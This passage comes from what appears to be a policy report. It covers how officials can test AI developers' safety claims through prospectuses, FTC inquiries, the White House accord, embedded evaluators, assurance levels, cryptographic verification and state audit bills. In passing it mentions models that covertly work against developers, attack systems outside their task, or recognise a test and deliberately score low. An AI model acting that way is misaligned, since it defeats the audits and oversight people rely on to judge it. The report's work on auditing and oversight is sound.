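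The founders' own wealth still depends on the share price. Each holds 241 to 245 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. If a long delay cut the price by a tenth, each would lose about $2 billion on paper. The Straits Times reports that they have pledged 80 percent of their equity to charity. If they keep that pledge, each would personally lose about $400 million, which is still a reason to dislike delays.

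### What Anthropic can afford

The accounts help officials estimate what a delay would cost, a figure they need to apply signalling theory and one that companies rarely disclose. At the end of September, Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, and $69.8 billion of purchase and lease commitments due within 12 months. It could therefore pay those commitments almost twice over, even before the share sale. Anthropic would struggle to argue that it can't afford to wait six weeks.

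A longer delay would be much harder. The same commitments total about $895 billion, roughly 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, and nearly all of that is for computing power and infrastructure. Anthropic said that more than 80 percent of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. It needs new models to pay those bills, so it will probably be more tempted to skip a delay as the payments fall due.

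### What SpaceX's offering adds

Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, sold shares in June 2026. About 38 of the 277 pages in its prospectus covered risks, or 14 percent, compared with about 80 of 261 pages, or 31 percent, in Anthropic's September draft.

These page counts are poor evidence that Anthropic cares more. SpaceX also sells rocket launches and satellite internet, so AI is a smaller part of its business, and a longer list may only reflect the caution of a company's lawyers. Officials would learn more by checking whether each company reported a delayed model, a named incident or a weakness in its tests.

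The Straits Times notes that SpaceX's offering concentrated power in Musk, while Anthropic spreads it among seven people. These founders have worked together for years and may rarely disagree, but an employee or regulator who wanted to stop a dangerous launch could at least appeal to seven people instead of one.

Anthropic's prospectus also shows that the two rivals depend on each other. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business up to $120.5 billion for computing power, about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running. SpaceX may be reluctant to expose bad conduct by such a large customer, which could limit how far legislators can rely on competitors to expose each other.

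### How the Federal Trade Commission can test a safety claim

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects people who buy a company's products, as securities law protects people who buy its shares. It enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026 the FTC demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Eight state attorneys general, who enforce similar state laws, have sued OpenAI. Neither the inquiry nor the suit has led to a finding against either company.

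The FTC treats a claim or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. A company must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim when it makes the claim. If a developer advertised that its model reliably refuses to help hackers, the FTC could ask for the test results the developer had when the ad ran, and results from a month later wouldn't count.

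The FTC can compare a developer's prospectus with its advertising. Anthropic told investors that regular use of its product could affect "mental health, cognitive development, and social behavior" in ways nobody fully understands, and that risks to children "may be particularly acute", according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). A developer that told investors this while advertising its chatbot as proven safe for teenagers would struggle to explain the contradiction.

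Promises about catastrophic risk fit the test less well than promises about child safety. A parent may choose a chatbot because its maker says it protects children, but few people choose one because its maker promised to pause training in an emergency. The FTC would have a stronger case if business customers had relied on a developer's safety framework.

The FTC also doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. That makes cases easier to win, but a finding of deception wouldn't by itself prove bad intentions, because a careless company could publish the same false sentence as a dishonest one.

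Penalties are often small the first time. According to the Los Angeles Times column, the FTC charged Google in 2011 with deceptively violating its users' privacy, then brought a second case a year later over users of Apple's browser. Google settled both without admitting wrongdoing and paid $22.5 million in the second, which was a record at the time and equals about three hours of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter.

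The first settlement was still useful because it put Google under an order that made its privacy promises enforceable. The 2012 penalty was for breaking that order. A similar order could subject a developer to penalties for breaking a voluntary safety promise, without a new law.

### Documents the companies never meant to publish

The FTC's demands for information may prove more valuable than any fine. The agency can require a company to hand over internal messages and test reports, answer written questions and provide witnesses under oath, and it can ask a judge to enforce these demands. The company's staff wrote most of those messages and reports for each other before any investigation began, so they are closer to what Jervis called indices than to signals.

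Officials have lacked this kind of evidence. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack couldn't ask who at OpenAI approved the restart of cybersecurity tests on 7 July, or what that person had read. Dated messages could show both. They could also show whether Anthropic wrote down its conditions for releasing a Mythos-class model before or after it decided to sell one.

Companies can withhold confidential legal advice from the FTC, and employees who expect an investigation may stop writing things down. The FTC also keeps most of what it collects confidential, so a state legislator may never see it. Congressional committees can ask for it, and complaints and settlements usually make some of it public.

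### Does an inquiry punish companies for being open?

A company that publishes more gives investigators more claims to check. Suppose two developers are equally careful, and each factual claim they publish about safety has a 1 percent chance of being wrong. A developer that publishes 200 claims can expect two false ones, while a developer that publishes 10 will probably have none. An agency that counted errors would penalize the more open company, and the industry's lawyers would advise developers to publish less.

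Admissions of danger carry a different risk. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) mentions a lawsuit in which advocacy groups allege that Anthropic and other developers knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm. A prospectus that warns of catastrophe helps show that the company knew of the danger. But Anthropic couldn't safely have omitted the warning, because investors could then have sued.

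Honest disclosure is legally safer than this suggests. A company doesn't deceive customers by telling them accurately that its tests are unreliable. Silence also carries some legal risk, because leaving out something important can be deceptive, although investigators find it easier to check a published claim than to discover an omission.

Anthropic's court fight over the Pentagon's supply-chain label adds a political complication. In August a district court found that the government had retaliated against the company, but in September a divided appeals court upheld the label, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. Its defenders could easily portray an FTC demand as further retaliation. That is harder to argue when OpenAI received one too, and it would be harder still if the FTC put identical questions to developers that publish very little. The FTC could also be more lenient about errors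 that a company found and corrected itself than about those investigators had to uncover.

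## Outside auditors and the White House accord

The Federal Trade Commission usually investigates claims that a company has already made to customers. An auditor can check those claims much earlier and with access that the public lacks. In September 2026, six companies promised to hire one.

Donald Trump and senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.) Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

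- monitoring of the models' abilities and alignment during training and use, with controls to keep them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same controls
- an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The auditor's task is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This is a narrow test, because a developer with weak controls would pass if they worked as it intended.

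The original text had no dates. Officials and the companies set some on 3 December, and Reuters quotes the White House's account of them.

| Deadline | What the companies should have done | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed the internal team and hired an external auditor | They "agreed" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a process for the internal controls | They "agreed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Set minimum internal standards for the controls | They "committed" |
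| 31 January 2027 | Had a board committee meet to review compliance | They "will aim to" |

The auditor arrives up to a month before the standards it is supposed to check, and the board committee may meet before the auditor has finished any of its work. An official should therefore expect little from the January review and ask for a second one later in the year.

### What officials could enforce

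The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no penalties and creates no new regulatory requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no government-appointed auditor or single way of testing, so each company can pick its own auditor and method. An uncommitted company could sign the accord as easily as a committed one, as was true of the 2023 commitments. The dates are an improvement on those commitments, because anyone can see on 1 January whether a company has named an auditor.

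Other laws could make parts of the accord enforceable. If a company includes its auditor in the safety framework it publishes under California's SB 53, the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if the company violates the framework. If a company tells customers that independent experts have checked its product, the Federal Trade Commission can investigate whether that is true.

The signatories also accepted that, in time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Legislators could copy the four layers almost word for word into a bill and ask each company whether it supports the bill.

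Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the approach as corporate self-policing. It also describes an interagency Super Intelligence Force, announced on 4 October, which is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. The report is therefore due around 1 February, the day after the last deadline, so the force could use it to list who had met the deadlines.

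### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In a September essay, Dario Amodei had proposed a more demanding arrangement in which outside evaluators would work inside AI developers, with access much like an employee's. Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would adopt this arrangement. In June, according to The Decoder, Amodei had gone further and called for compulsory testing by qualified third parties, with a government agency able to block or withdraw dangerous models.

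Anthropic has since given six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal systems. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* says the access roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing the redacted material.

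Most evaluators will get less. Anthropic is setting up three tiers.

| Tier | Access | Who decides what the public reads |
|---|---|---|
| First, which includes the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio | Enough for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Second | More information | The evaluator, apart from redactions it can dispute in public |
| Third, so far only METR | Much like an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

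METR's terms clearly improve on earlier practice. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety experiments on a model with downloadable weights, a nondisclosure agreement required it to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. Before Anthropic announced METR's access, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers published, to protect their trade secrets. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had become more open as the talks went on.

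The companies have some reason to worry about leaks, because an evaluator with an employee's access is one more target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The comparison slightly overstates METR's independence, because bank examiners work for the government and a bank can't ask them to leave, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. An official could ask Anthropic how much notice it must give to end METR's access, and whether it would have to explain why.

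The new access should at least let METR check more of what Anthropic reports. When METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report, it noted that the section relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR had seen some of that evidence through other collaborations.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November, the day California sued the company. It promised "deep access" to some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Most of the details below come from Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

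| Assessor | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
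| Goodfire | Study what happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Zvi welcomes the agreements, which no law required, and thinks the assessors are credible. He also concludes that they don't meet Altman's pledge. The assessors have no access to the staff's internal chat, and none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the assessors' teams and chooses which employees they can speak to. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

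Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, says that during his last week there he saw outside auditors bargaining for small improvements in access. He says he asked colleagues why, since Altman had already promised far more, and nobody had a good answer. He may hold a grudge, but the published terms support his account.

OpenAI presents the work as a first phase and intends to give Transluce broader access in early 2027. It also links the assessments to the White House accord, and they probably satisfy the accord's looser wording. An official who wants to know which promise the company is keeping can ask, without technical training, whether assessors can choose whom to interview and whether they can read staff messages about a launch. An ordinary OpenAI safety researcher can presumably do both.

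Under its terms, Apollo can't publish something it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions. Such a refusal could be revealing, and officials should read it much as they would read a developer's silence about a test result.

### Why scope matters more than the fee

Hiring an auditor costs very little by a frontier developer's standards, so paying the fee is almost no evidence of a developer's intentions. The risk that the auditor will find and publish a problem separates committed developers from uncommitted ones.

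Suppose a damaging public finding would cost a developer 200, and being believed is worth 70, as in the earlier example of a delayed launch. A thorough audit has a 10 percent chance of producing such a finding at a committed developer and a 60 percent chance at an uncommitted one. The expected costs are 20 and 120, and only the first is below 70, so only the committed developer agrees to the audit.

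An uncommitted developer that can choose the audit's scope may steer the auditor away from its worst records. If this cuts the chance of a damaging finding from 60 to 20 percent, the developer's expected cost falls to 40, and it hires an auditor too. Officials then can't learn anything about a developer's intentions from its decision to hire one. A veto over publication has the same effect, because it removes the risk that a damaging finding will become public.

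By this reasoning, Anthropic's agreement with METR is better evidence of intention than OpenAI's four agreements, and all five are better evidence than a signature on the accord. Anthropic's agreement would be stronger evidence if METR also had a right to stay.

### Four levels of assurance

An official who receives an audit report needs to know how much it rules out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., January 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose.

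| Level | Time and rough cost | Access | What a good result would mean | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, with filters on and off, and a few internal documents | Standard tests found no glaring danger in this system | Practice may differ from the documents, and the company could be hiding almost anything |
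| AAL-2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Samples of training logs, records of computing power, past incidents, and interviews across departments | The company followed its own rules in the areas sampled | Problems elsewhere, secret training, or sustained concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | The inside of every model, any process or decision, and all relevant staff | Major hidden training runs are unlikely | Very sophisticated deception, or tampered hardware |
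| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware inspections, several separate teams, and surprise visits | The company kept the rules even if it was trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The difference between the second and third levels matters most for judging intention. Suppose that, of 100 developers, 70 are sound, 20 are careless and 10 are deliberately hiding something. If an AAL-2 audit catches 70 percent of the careless developers but only 20 percent of the deceivers, 84 developers pass, of which 70 are sound, 6 are careless and 8 are deceiving. The share of careless developers falls from 20 percent to about 7 percent among those that pass, while the share of deceivers falls only from 10 percent to 9.5 percent. A clean AAL-2 report should therefore reassure officials about a company's competence but barely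 about its honesty.

Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-2 would be ready by mid-2026. They were much less sure about the higher levels, but thought that if serious investment started soon, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

METR's position at Anthropic seems to fit best at AAL-2. It has some features of AAL-3, but that level requires full access to the models' internals, and Anthropic does not disclose the architecture. OpenAI's agreements look like AAL-1 with some features of AAL-2. They cover particular training runs and tests in depth, but nobody is examining the company as a whole. The accord does not specify a level, so a three-week test using an ordinary customer's access might satisfy it.

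Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want every conclusion to state which model version and safeguards it covers, and to expire when those change. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, so an annual audit would be describing a replaced model for most of the year. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company withholds access without a good reason, as financial auditors do.

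Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which have since become OpenAI's assessors. Its lead author works for AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing. They all stand to gain from more audits, though they openly acknowledge that the cheaper ones prove little.

### The trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should pay an auditor comes from the western Indian state of Gujarat, which required many polluting plants to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee.

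Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator. Their two-year trial covered 473 plants, and they randomly chose 233 for a new system. In those plants:

- the researchers assigned the auditor at random
- the auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool
- independent technicians repeated a random sample of the auditor's readings
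- in the second year, more accurate auditors earned more

The other plants carried on as before. The researchers sent technicians to both groups of plants to find out what was really coming out of the chimneys and drains.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the technicians found that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the legal limit, as would be expected if someone had made them up so that the plants would pass.

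Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully on the plants that hadn't hired them, so the difference can't simply come from better firms getting the new contracts.

The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, a modest drop relative to the usual variation between plants. The worst polluters made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator saved its heavy penalties for extreme cases and could now identify them.

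The trial simultaneously changed how auditors were chosen, who paid them and how their work was checked, so nobody can say how much a central pool would achieve alone.

### What carries over to AI

AI developers choose their auditors too, and some pay them. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will fund the work of Accenture, the consulting firm it named as its first embedded evaluator, while the nonprofits it is discussing pilots with would use their own money. Accenture also runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, and the Gujarat auditors show why that rule is reasonable.

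Zvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Turning down that much money suggests independence, but Goodfire could become a takeover target again.

An auditor funded by donations doesn't have to charge developers a fee. Donors committed about $71 million to METR in six months, enough to pay for dozens of AAL-2 audits. But METR still depends on developers for access.

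Randomly assigning auditors would be harder than in Gujarat because so few are qualified. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so an official who reads its reports on the two companies relies on the same group's methods for both. Financial rules often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's fees. An AI auditor whose only clients were the six signatories, each paying the same, would get nearly 17 percent of its fees from each.

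Many of the people who could audit AI developers own shares in one. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. They also propose public registers of conflicts and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. At AAL-3, they want someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit.

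The repeated readings in Gujarat may be the easiest part to copy. A second team could receive the same version of a model and rerun a random fifth of the first team's tests. If the first team had been too lenient, the two sets of results would differ. The comparison would be harder to interpret than two soot measurements, because a model can give different answers to the same question and two skilled teams can get different behaviour from it.

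A larger difference is that Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant and a regulator that could punish a plant for exceeding it. AI has no agreed limit for how often a model may, for example, attack a system outside its task. An honest auditor can report that a model did so in 29 percent of runs, but someone else has to decide whether that is too many and what the developer must do about it. Plants in Gujarat had a reason to cut their emissions because accurate reports went to the regulator, while under the accord the reports go to a committee of the company's own board.

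### Proof that doesn't depend on trust

Officials could eventually check some claims without having to trust the developer or its auditor. For example, a company could use cryptography to show that it ran a particular hacking test on the model it sells.

1. The developer computes a fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that changes if a single weight changes, and gives it to the auditor.
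2. It loads the weights and the test into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a chip that even the machine's owner can't look into.
3. The chip runs the test and signs the result, along with the fingerprint, using a secret key that the manufacturer built in.
4. The auditor checks the signature. Later it asks for the fingerprint of the model that customers are using and compares the two.

The auditor then knows that the result came from this test on this model, without needing to see the weights. The developer doesn't need to see the test questions either, so it can't train the model to answer them.

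The method relies on trusting the chip manufacturer instead of the developer. Nvidia makes most of these chips, sells them to the other signatories and signed the accord itself. AAL-4 therefore includes taking sample chips apart to look for tampering.

The technology is immature. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried evaluations in secure enclaves on Nvidia chips, using software from the nonprofit OpenMined, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. A simpler method, available at AAL-2, compares statistical patterns in the answers of the audited model and the one sold to customers. This gives weaker proof, but would probably detect the substitution of an entirely different model.

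Proving that a company has done nothing else is much harder, because an auditor would have to account for all its computing power. A developer with 100,000 chips has 9 million chip-days in a 90-day quarter. If its records cover 99 percent of them, 90,000 are unaccounted for. If removing a model's safeguards through further training took 1,000 chip-days, the unrecorded time would be enough to do it 90 times. An audit with 99 percent coverage might therefore rule out a secret rival to the company's main model, but not a secret version with the safeguards removed.

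Even a perfect proof of compliance wouldn't show that the rule was adequate. A safety framework might let a company release any model that scores below 80 on a biology test. The chip could prove to everyone that a model scored 74, but if models become useful to a weapon-maker at 50, the company would have complied with a rule that allows the release of dangerous models. The chip's signature would also be equally valid if the model had recognised the test and deliberately scored low.

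### State bills on auditors

Officials who don't want to rely on the accord can require audits by law. California removed the audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it, but three other state bills each deal with a different part of the problem of auditors.

Illinois's SB 315 requires developers to undergo outside audits. Anthropic backed the bill, and The Decoder groups it with SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as a transparency measure. A requirement like this fixes the main weakness of a voluntary system, which is that a company can choose to have no auditor. But a company that can still choose and pay its auditor has the same freedom as the factories in Gujarat.

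As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have rewarded AI developers for voluntary certification. The state's Attorney General would have approved private bodies to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would have gained some protection against lawsuits over injuries. Developers would also have had a reason to choose the most lenient certifier, and the protection would have reduced the pressure on them from courts. The arrangement would have been worthwhile only if the state quickly withdrew its approval from lax certifiers.

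The 2025 version of California's AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report their misconduct. The register would not have required any developer to be audited, but legislators could have used it to see who the auditors were and whether anyone had complained about them.

The approaches work better together, since a duty to hire an auditor is more useful when someone oversees the auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest a body modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American listed companies, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. A state could also have that body collect the fees and assign the auditors. If each of the six signatories paid $5 million a year, the $30 million would pay for continuing audits of all six at the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, with some left over for a second team to repeat part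 of the work.
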